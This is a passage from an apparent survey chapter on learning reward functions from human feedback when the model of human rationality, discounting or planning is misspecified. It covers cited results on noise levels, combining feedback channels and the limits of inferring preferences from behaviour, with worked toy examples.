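It is easy to find practical examples in which every channel has the same error. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes simulated people who answer every type of question with β = 20, while the learner fixes β at 1. The error is large but the same for every type of question, so the rescaling argument gives little reason to worry.

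### Noise that varies within one channel

A single channel is safe only if the same β applies to every comparison in it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three items, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0, where β depends on how easily people notice the difference between the items in a pair. People prefer A to B and A to C only slightly, with log-odds of ε in both cases, but they prefer B to C strongly, with log-odds of 5ε. The majority prefers the better item in every pair. Yet a standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair gives scores of about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B first. No set of three scores can reproduce all three preferences, and the strong preference for B over C pushes B's score above A's.

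β can vary by feature too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, while its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does. A single assumed β attributes all of the variation to indifference.

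A wrong β can do harm even with only one channel if the size of the reward is limited. Many studies fix the length of the weights at 1 to remove the ambiguity of scale, which makes the traveller's true weights (0.71, 0.71). If the app then learns from bookings alone and again assumes twice his true β, it can't compensate by shrinking both weights. The best fit instead lowers the well-measured beach weight and raises the poorly measured museum weight to keep the length at 1. This gives (0.38, 0.93), so the app wrongly picks the museum over two beach afternoons.

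### Overestimating and underestimating β

The largest study of wrong noise levels, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023), fixes the length this way. It used 10 × 10 grids with tiles in four colours, where the unknown reward gives each colour a value. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops. For a stop, the person saw the robot's whole planned route and made a noisily rational choice of where to end it, based on the reward collected up to that point.

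Three versions of the learner received the same kinds of feedback. The default version assumed β = 1, and the oracle version used the true β. The fitted version first estimated β in a calibration phase. The person gave feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew, and the learner chose the β that made this feedback most likely. Each version then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. Regret ran from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for behaviour no better than random.

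When people were very noisy, the default version had much higher regret than the fitted one, which did about as well as the oracle. When people were more reliable than the default assumed, the three versions had similar regret. Overestimating β therefore raised regret far more than underestimating it. Underestimating β increased the error in the weights but hardly worsened the robot's behaviour.

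Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry. The most useful concerns mistakes. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some shortfall in true reward, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−assumed β × shortfall)

With a shortfall of 1, the true reward function can give the mistake a probability of up to 0.37 if the assumed β is 1, but no more than 0.00005 if it is 10. So at the higher value, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. Another proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident. At β = 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever the person does, and as β grows, it discards every reward function under which the chosen option was not the best.

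The remaining proposition states that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate under any assumed β. This is wrong as stated. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, which also depends on the reward. For example, if the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and a traveller correctly picks a beach afternoon over a free one, the weights of length 1 that make this choice most likely are (1, 0) for any positive β. The case for low values of β therefore rests on the danger of high ones and on the simulations, not on a proof that low values do no harm.

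*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides independent support for this. It reports a test with four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, and four assumed values of β for each. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed β was below the true one.

That is reasonable advice for one channel, but it doesn't prevent errors when channels are combined. Suppose the travel app assumes β = 0.5 for both channels. This is correct for bookings and too low for comparisons, so the app overestimates neither β. But the comparisons' β is still wrong by a factor of 4 relative to the bookings'. The combined weights are (1.3, 3.7), exactly double the earlier ones, so the app picks the museum again.

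### Systematic biases treated as noise

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a fitted β could compensate for biases that the learner did not model. They simulated three kinds of biased demonstrators. Short-sighted demonstrators discounted later rewards too heavily, extremal ones gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a route, and optimistic ones overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Reversing the sign in the optimism model produced pessimists. In this test, the oracle had a correct model of the bias.

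Fitting β reduced regret under the short-sighted and extremal biases. With both biases at once, mean regret was 0.37 for the default β, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Much of the gain seems to come from a lower β that keeps the learner from giving too much weight to biased behaviour. For short-sighted demonstrators, Ghosal and colleagues found that the gap between the default and fitted versions narrowed when they lowered the default to 0.5 and widened when they raised it to 5.

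Fitting β gave no gain under optimism, because the best β varied from one reward function to another and a value fitted on calibration rewards did not carry over to the reward the learner had to find. When optimism was extreme, no reward function combined with noisy rationality came close to the behaviour, whereas almost every reward function matched extremely short-sighted behaviour about equally well. Fitting also helped with short-sighted comparisons, over a narrower range, but made no significant difference for short-sighted stops.

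A bias may affect some channels and not others. Optimism distorts demonstrations, because the person has to predict where each move will lead, but it doesn't affect comparisons of two finished routes. So for an optimistic person, switching to comparisons would help more than refitting β for demonstrations.

### Asking through the wrong channel

Many systems use β to choose which feedback to request. The usual rule picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the reward before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. A wrong β distorts both the predicted gain and what the system infers from the answer.

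Suppose the app has to determine whether the traveller prefers beaches or museums. Its model treats both as equally likely and fixes the gap between them at 1 point either way. The app can ask him to compare them once, or it can request a demonstration that involves four such choices. His β is 0.1 in demonstrations and 10 in comparisons, but the app uses 1 for both. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

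| Query | Gain the app predicts with β = 1 | Gain available with the true β |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with four choices | 0.48 | 0.007 |
| One comparison | 0.16 | 0.999 |

The app requests the demonstration and learns almost nothing from it, when a single comparison would have answered the question. It then interprets the demonstration with β = 1, which makes the result worse. His four choices are nearly random, and 28% of the time at least three of them favor the wrong answer. In those cases, the app assigns the wrong answer a probability of at least 88%.

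Ghosal and colleagues measured both effects by giving the learner either the correct or the default values of β for choosing queries, and separately for interpreting the answers. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. Using the correct values to choose queries mattered most. When the learner requested comparisons, interpreting them with a β that was too low did little harm. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, and the default was 10. Demonstrations were the most reliable channel and the learner mostly requested them even with the default values, so the harm came from treating the answers as more reliable than they were.

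The most informative channel can depend on β even when β is the same for every channel. In these grids, demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, while comparisons were most informative when people were noisy. A demonstrator chooses among many routes, most of which reveal little, and a noisy demonstrator often takes one of those. A comparison can be restricted to two revealing options. This weakens the case for the common recipe of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. That recipe did well in Jeon and colleagues' simulations, where the learner had the correct human model.

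### Calibration with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitting β with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which appeared on the screen as a list of points per colour. To make demonstrations hard, the game ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. For each reward function, the learner used a β fitted to that person's feedback on the other four.

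Fitting reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two channels (p = 0.0001). Fitting made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The study is good evidence that fitting helps when one channel is much noisier than another. It does not show how often that happens, because the designers built the difference into the interface. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so they provide less evidence than trials from 35 separate people would.

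The harder problem is that calibration requires a reward function the learner already knows. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people can be made to adopt a given reward, and that they chose it for simplicity rather than practicality. Points on a screen guided the participants in both calibration and testing. People expressing their own wishes may be more or less careful. Their wishes also aren't measured in points, so the fitted β has no obvious meaning outside the game. The ratio of the channels' β values, which is what combining them requires, is more likely to carry over.

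### Estimating β without a known reward

Several methods estimate relative noise from the feedback itself. Most compare people rather than kinds of feedback, but the mathematics is similar when two sources share one reward. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) recover the ratios between trainers' values of β from the trainers' choices alone, assuming that all the trainers want the same thing.

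*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a β for each worker and a score for each item, using an algorithm that alternates between the two and fixes the overall scale by convention. Tested on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, the algorithm ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a model that treated all workers alike. The gain was larger on a smaller set of judgements about reading difficulty, at 69.59% against 68.04%. The gain on faces may be so small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with obvious answers. When Shejole and colleagues added enough fake workers to make up 44% of the total, the simpler model's accuracy fell substantially, while their algorithm's held up. In simulations with few comparisons, however, estimating so many extra values added noise.

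In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove a sufficient condition for recovering the ratio from comparisons. It holds if the comparisons link all the items into one network, and the experts are linked to each other by pairs of items that both have judged and whose rewards differ. The data then determine the rewards and the values of β up to a common scale, a constant added to every reward, and a sign. The sign is ambiguous because the method allows negative values of β, for experts who consistently prefer the worse option, and reversing every sign fits the data equally well. The method chooses the sign that agrees with the majority of experts. It chose correctly in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, and in none with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. With only two channels there is no majority, so a designer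 would have to assume that both values of β are positive.

The travel app meets a version of the overlap condition because both channels cover both features. Comparisons give both beaches and museums four times the weight that bookings do, so a single ratio of 4 reconciles the channels and recovers the right direction. If he had booked only beaches and compared only museums, the app could not tell a fourfold difference in β from a fourfold difference in how much he likes them. Even with overlap, the app needs more data than it has, because the gap between the channels' estimates is 1.5 on each feature, only about 1.4 standard errors. Ten times as much data would settle whether the gap is real and, unlike in the robot's case, would also show how to correct it.

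Liu and colleagues let β, the annotator's reliability, depend on facts about the annotator, such as age or expertise. Their proof that reliability can be separated from the size of the reward requires one part of that dependence to be known in advance, so the method still needs one calibration assumption.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for every comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias explains the person's choice, and a high probability lowers β. In their main tests, simulated annotators favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and models trained with the adjusted β chose biased answers less often than models trained without it. The method needs about 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, and a validation set to tune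 the adjustment. A poor judge could assign different values of β to equally reliable answers, which would create the kind of distortion in Xing's three-item example.

Further information has to come from outside the choices. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward better than random queries. Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing dataset of 31,854 judgements about tilted bars, 25 people averaged 2.2 seconds when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice gave almost none. The same people differed sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to a given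 gap. Kinds of feedback may differ less than people do, but a factor of 2.4 was enough to mislead the travel app.

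## Demonstrations read with a slightly wrong model of planning

An error in β misjudges how carefully people choose. A learner can also misjudge how people plan, which matters most for demonstrations.

Suppose a kitchen robot learns to bake by watching a cook. (This example and its calculations are illustrations, not published results.) The cook can bake her dough now for a loaf worth 8 points, or let it rest, which earns 0 points, and bake a loaf worth 10 one step later. Her discount factor γ, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, is 0.90. Resting the dough is therefore worth 0 + 0.90 × 10 = 9 to her, and with β = 1 she does so 73% of the time. The robot has the right β but assumes that γ is 0.91.

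### When a wrong human model still finds the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors of this kind a learner can tolerate. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring a reward function from demonstrations.) They treat a human model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let R* be the true reward function, g the way the person really behaves, and f the model the learner assumes. With unlimited data the learner sees the policy g(R*), and it settles on a reward function R_h that explains this policy:

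f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R_h is equivalent to R* for every possible R*. The definition also requires that f recovers an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the learner never sees behaviour its model rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stronger requires them to put all policies in the same order, which matters if the system can't reach the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions order policies the same way if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The operations are multiplying by a positive constant; potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later in amounts that discounting cancels out; and redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's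 possible outcomes but keeps their average.

The analysis covers perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the maximum causal entropy model, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping her choices random. The table lists the errors that each model tolerates.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ordering |
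|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

The Boltzmann model is much more robust than the assumption of perfect play, but even its weaker guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted commuter, who took the better route only 38% of the time. The result for β agrees with the travel app example, where bookings alone ranked the options correctly. The result doesn't cover the version of the app that fixed the length of the weights at 1, because no weights of that length could reproduce the traveller's bookings under the wrong β. It also doesn't cover combining two channels, where wrong values of β reversed the app's ranking.

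No model in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong dynamics (mistaken beliefs about what each action leads to). In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ordering, but left the question for later work.

### How wrong the reward can be

Answering that question requires a measure of distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between their values is a poor measure because it doesn't reflect how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the values a great deal but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are close together, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite ways.

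Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the STARC distance instead. To compute it, one takes all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, and picks the smallest. Dividing this version by its length gives a standardised reward s(R). The distance is half the gap between two standardised rewards:

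d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance d between two reward functions is 0 when they order all policies identically and 1 when they order them in opposite ways. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies is at distance 0.5 from every one that isn't. The distance also bounds the worst-case regret of acting on R₂ instead of R₁. As a share of the range of returns possible under R₁, this regret is at most one fixed multiple of d and at least another.

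In the kitchen there is only one real choice, so a learned reward that has any preference is at distance 0 or 1 from the truth. Let x be the reward for resting the dough and y the reward for the rested loaf, and suppose the robot already knows that a loaf baked at once is worth 8. From the cook's behaviour it concludes that x + 0.91y = 9. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, including these two:

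| x (resting) | y (rested loaf) | Resting first at γ = 0.91 | Resting first at γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.89 | 9 | 8.90 |
| −173 | 200 | 9 | 7 |

Both pairs fit her behaviour perfectly under the robot's model. But at her real discount factor of 0.90, the pair with y = 200 makes resting worth less than the 8 points for baking at once, which reverses her preference. If the robot had assumed 0.90, every pair it could have chosen would have made resting worth 9, and the ambiguity would have been harmless.

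Judging the outcome at 0.91 doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 0.91 reflects the cook's real interests and 0.90 comes from slight short-sightedness. If her true rewards were x = 189 and y = −200, she would behave as before, since 189 − 180 = 9. At 0.91, resting would be worth only 7 to her, but the robot would still learn that she is better off resting.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment where actions have any effect. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no method can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. This is because the same behaviour fits reward functions that are almost opposite, and no estimate can be closer than about 0.5 to both. A guarantee of 0.5 would be no better than a reward function with no preferences. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and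 orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, although they describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

Estimates of the human discount rate vary fairly widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely. People may not even have a single rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that human discounting is hyperbolic, meaning that impatience is greatest over short delays. Whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting is an open question.

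The same limit of 0.5 applies to any error in the dynamics. In an example from the 2024 paper on sensitivity, a demonstrator walks on a slippery grid, where trying to go right moves them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One way to fill in the example is with a reward function that gives +1 for each of these outcomes and another that gives −1 for straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1, so if the rewards for moving left are the same numbers with opposite signs, demonstrators with either reward function behave identically. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

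Another theorem shows that no continuous human model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward produces only a small change in behaviour, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 against all small changes in the policy, whatever their cause. Suppose the cook preferred resting by only 0.01 points. She would rest the dough 50.25% of the time, and a shift to 49.75% would reverse the learned preference. This error is less alarming than a distance of 1 makes it look, because she would lose only 0.01 points. Requiring reward functions to have a fixed size doesn't help, because almost all of that size can come from offsetting terms that don't change the ordering.

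### Why these are worst cases

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee in this framework. The theorems therefore prove that a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, but they don't measure how often inference fails. In the kitchen example, the learned preference reverses only if y exceeds 100, which is the cook's 1-point preference for resting divided by the 0.01 error in the discount factor. Her true rewards are at most 10, so a learner that favoured small rewards would pick the harmless pair.

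Knowledge about the reward function can rule out the extreme pairs. If resting is known to be worth nothing in itself, y must be 9.89, an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate note that their negative result for the discount factor disappears if only one transition in the environment has nonzero reward, but this is because discounting then has no effect on which policies are optimal.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) obtains a milder result. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that demonstrators trade reward against randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model. Under these assumptions, using the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behaviour. The method also collects demonstrations under different dynamics, because each set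 of dynamics reveals different parts of the reward. For example, if the cook could also rest dough without baking it, her choices would reveal x directly.

### A bound for well-behaved human models

Hong and Bhatia reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by parameters θ and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They don't measure performance because the system may later act in an unknown environment, and in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss.

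Hong and Bhatia's negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed human model and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and for whom every observed action is the most likely one, yet the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and low numbers are better if θ is near 0. The person's θ is near 0, but she hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that she almost never picks a number inside it, which keeps her close to the model. If the only demonstration is 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias must fall exactly on the observed actions and the demonstrations must be unrepresentative.

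Their positive result is the bound

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. Roughly, an action that loses its appeal as θ rises can't regain it as θ rises further. Hong and Bhatia give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

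The published proof has a gap because it drops a term that can be negative. It treats the term as a divergence, which can't be negative, but the term's data come from the true reward and its probabilities from the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives the same bound. The learner picks the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for each action. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, the loss at the true θ exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. The loss at the true θ is also exactly D above the lowest loss any model could achieve, so it exceeds the learner's minimum by at most D. The squared error is therefore at most 2D ÷ c. Only the assumed model has to meet the curvature condition, whereas Hong and Bhatia require it of the real person too.

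For a short-sighted demonstrator, they also bound D by a multiple of the error in the discount factor:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ error| ÷ ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

With two actions and a largest reward of 10, this formula allows a divergence of up to 44 in the kitchen, but the actual divergence is about 0.001. The formula shows that a small enough error in γ barely changes the predictions, but it is far too loose to use as an estimate.

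In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others discounted later rewards too steeply. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the learner's model of the demonstrator and the demonstrator's actual behavior. Hong and Bhatia found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad.

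They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The reward error fell steadily as the learner's human model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation policy. The error was bound to be small once the model matched the behaviour exactly, so the useful finding is that it did not rise sharply before then.

Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close in θ yet have opposite orderings. They also object that Hong and Bhatia assume a unique best-fitting reward, when most real problems have many, and leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. The uniqueness assumption matters most because it explains the apparent conflict between the two papers. In the kitchen, the robot's loss is the same for every pair with x + 0.91y = 9. The loss has no curvature along that line, so c is zero and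 the bound gives no limit. Hong and Bhatia's condition and experiments both exclude the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's theorem depends on. Each experiment had only one unknown number, so two large rewards could not offset each other.

### Options the person never considered

A planner can also fail by overlooking options, as the shopper who never noticed the cheap peanuts did. Freedman and colleagues test a similar bias in demonstrations. Their simulated person takes the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so she considers only routes that finish at the goal square. She overlooks the best route, which avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, and demonstrates a long route through lava instead. The robot assumes that she rejected the safe route, so it infers a badly wrong reward. Its regret is 0.67 compared with a robot that knows which routes she considered.

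They also prove that such mistakes can cause no loss on average. Suppose a person would choose the same option from either of two lists, and the robot assumes she has one list when she has the other. If each list is equally likely to be hers, the expected regret is zero, because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. Since this is an average over many different mistakes, it doesn't apply to a robot that always makes the same mistake about the same person.

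The type of mistake also affects the robot's confidence. When the robot's list and the person's list both contained the best option, the robot tended to be overconfident if its list left out some of the person's other options and underconfident if its list was too long. Overconfidence does extra harm when a system combines channels, because it gives a faulty channel more weight in the product of likelihoods.

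Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, but their reason is regret. When the robot's list was too long and the best option was on both its list and the person's, the robot did slightly better on average than one with the correct list. A long list also makes the worst mistakes less likely, because those happened only when the robot's list left out some of the person's options.

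### Adding rewards and multiplying likelihoods

Suppose each channel, taken alone, passes Skalse and Abate's test and yields a reward function equivalent to the true one. Whether the combination passes depends on how the system combines them. Adding the reward functions is safe, and the proof is short. (The proofs and calculations in this part are not from the papers.)

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under reward functions R₁ and R₂, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so for positive a and b, the expected return under aR₁ + bR₂ is aJ₁(π) + bJ₂(π).

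- If R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies, each of these policies maximises both terms, so it maximises the sum. Any other policy falls short on both terms, so it isn't optimal for the sum. The optimal policies are therefore unchanged.
- If R₁ and R₂ order policies identically, then whenever one policy beats another under R₁ it also beats it under R₂, and so it beats it under the sum. A tie under R₁ is also a tie under R₂ and under the sum. The ordering is therefore unchanged.

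The argument extends to any number of channels and to reward functions that are only roughly right. If every channel's reward is within some STARC distance of the truth, and that distance is below 0.71, then any weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights is also within that distance. This holds because the step that removes shaping and redistribution is linear, so it turns a weighted sum of rewards into the sum of their reduced versions, with the same weights. The reduced rewards within a given angle of the truth form a cone, and for angles below 90 degrees, adding two members of the cone gives another member. The sum is therefore no further from the truth than the worst channel, although it can still be further than the best channel.

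If the delivery robot chooses among four routes, the weights from demonstrations, (0.4, −0.6), and from ratings, (−0.6, 0.4), are each at a STARC distance of 0.63 from the truth. Their sum, (−0.2, −0.2), has exactly the right direction, whereas multiplying the likelihoods gave (0.3, 0.3), the exact opposite of the truth. The sum's direction is exactly right because the two errors are symmetric. If each bias had been 1.5 instead of 1.0, each set of weights would have been more than 90 degrees from the truth, and the sum would also have been (0.3, 0.3).

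Multiplying likelihoods does not guarantee this, because the product can take each feature mainly from a different channel, so the result need not be a positive sum of the channels' rewards. Suppose two groups of people rate the steps in the cook's kitchen, and both value a loaf baked at once at 8. The first group rates each step by what it delivers, so resting gets 0 and the rested loaf gets 10. The second group rates each step by the progress it makes, so resting gets 9 and the rested loaf gets 0. At γ = 0.90, resting first is worth 9 under either group's ratings and under their average.

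Now let the first group supply nine tenths of the information about resting and the second group nine tenths of the information about the rested loaf. The combined-error formula averages the ratings separately for each step:

resting = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9

rested loaf = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Resting first is now worth 0.9 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.8, so the robot bakes immediately. The reward now gives the final loaf almost no value, because each group's ratings get the least weight at the step where that group records the loaf's value. If the information matrices were proportional, the product would reduce to an ordinary weighted average and the guarantee would hold again.

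A bound like Hong and Bhatia's still holds when a system multiplies the channels' likelihoods, but it can tighten while the estimate gets worse. Multiplying the likelihoods adds the channels' losses, so their divergences and curvatures add too. The squared error is at most twice the total divergence divided by the smallest curvature in any direction. For the delivery robot, in the quadratic approximation, each channel has a total divergence of 4.5 and a smallest curvature of 1, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.0. Together the channels have a total divergence of 9 and a smallest curvature of 10, which lowers the bound to 1.34, but the actual error rises from 1.00 to 1.27.

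Adding rewards has a serious drawback of its own, since every channel has to determine the whole reward function. A channel with no information about a feature still contributes some value for it, which may come from the prior or from chance. Multiplying likelihoods avoids this because such a channel doesn't affect the estimate for that feature. This is the main reason to prefer multiplying when the human models are good.

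### Several imperfect sources of comparisons

The theorems so far assume unlimited data. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study how much a system loses while learning from several faulty sources. In each of K episodes, the system follows its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once. Each of M sources then names the better of the two trajectories, and their answers are independent given the trajectories. A source's probability of preferring the current policy's trajectory may deviate from the ideal probability, but each source's absolute deviations can sum to at most ω over the K episodes. Regret is the shortfall, summed over episodes, in the ideal probability that the current policy's trajectory beats the reference trajectory.

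Their algorithm gives less weight to episodes about which it is still uncertain, so that deviations in those episodes can't pull the estimate far. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with known dynamics, its regret is at most

√(K ÷ M) + ω

Unknown dynamics add further terms. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K ÷ M) and ω. Adding sources reduces the part due to noise but not the part due to deviation. For K = 10,000, the bound is as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

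| Sources | Noise term | Bound with ω = 20 | Bound with ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | 520 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 510 |

A budget of 20 means an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points per comparison. A budget of 500 corresponds to a constant bias of 5 percentage points, at which even 100 sources barely help. With a constant bias, ω grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode never falls to zero. The favourable part of the theory therefore applies to biases that are rare or fade with time, but hurry, anchoring and short-sightedness may be frequent and persistent.

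How a system pools its sources still matters a great deal. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a method that treats all answers as unbiased has regret of at least about ω√K or K, whichever is smaller, where K is the number of episodes. With ω = 20 and 10,000 episodes, regret is at least about 2,000 instead of 120 or less. Extra sources don't prevent this if they share a bias. All the sources in this analysis answer the same kind of question, so the bounds don't cover a system that combines comparisons with demonstrations or ratings.

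## Two channels that cannot separate bias from preference

Every estimate so far has relied on a human model fixed in advance, and such models are wrong. A designer can't solve this by learning the human model and the reward function together from feedback alone, because a bias and a preference can produce exactly the same behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair. One part is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair is compatible with it if

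p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose a sprinkler controller observes a gardener who waters his lawn on dry evenings, except Thursdays, and never after rain. (The gardener and the calculations about him are illustrations, not published results.) The following four pairs fit his behavior perfectly.

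| Planner | Reward function | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly rational: plans ahead but forgets on Thursdays | Green grass is good | Water on dry Thursdays too |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Copy him, Thursdays included |
| Anti-rational: does what the nearly rational planner would do for the opposite reward | Green grass is bad | Let the lawn die |
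| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

Most people would use the nearly rational pair to describe him. Under the greedy pair, he never makes a mistake, because the reward function includes every habit as a preference.

No policy guarantees the controller low regret either. For any policy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R. At least one of those regrets is therefore at least half the gap, and both reward functions are compatible with what the gardener does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem of this kind to show that, for any policy, some compatible reward function gives at least half of the largest possible regret.

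Even if we rule out the anti-rational planner as absurd, opposite rewards can fit the same choice by someone who plans sensibly. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, based on his manner, that his hand is even better. These two reward functions are exact opposites.

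### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When many explanations fit the data, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps.

- Running a planner on its reward function produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
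- The greedy and indifferent pairs need only a program for π and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum.
- Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function takes only a few symbols, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the true one.
- The true pair probably needs more information than π, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

For the gardener, that extra information includes whether he forgets on Thursdays or wants a night off. For real people, it would include why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

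The second and third steps hold in any programming language where the extra lines are short, though one could invent a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol. The fourth step is a conjecture and may be false. The shortest program that predicts a person might work by simulating what he wants and how he plans, in which case the true pair would need little code beyond the policy. Even then, the true pair would only be about as short as the greedy and indifferent ones, and the anti-rational pair would still be within a few symbols of it in length.

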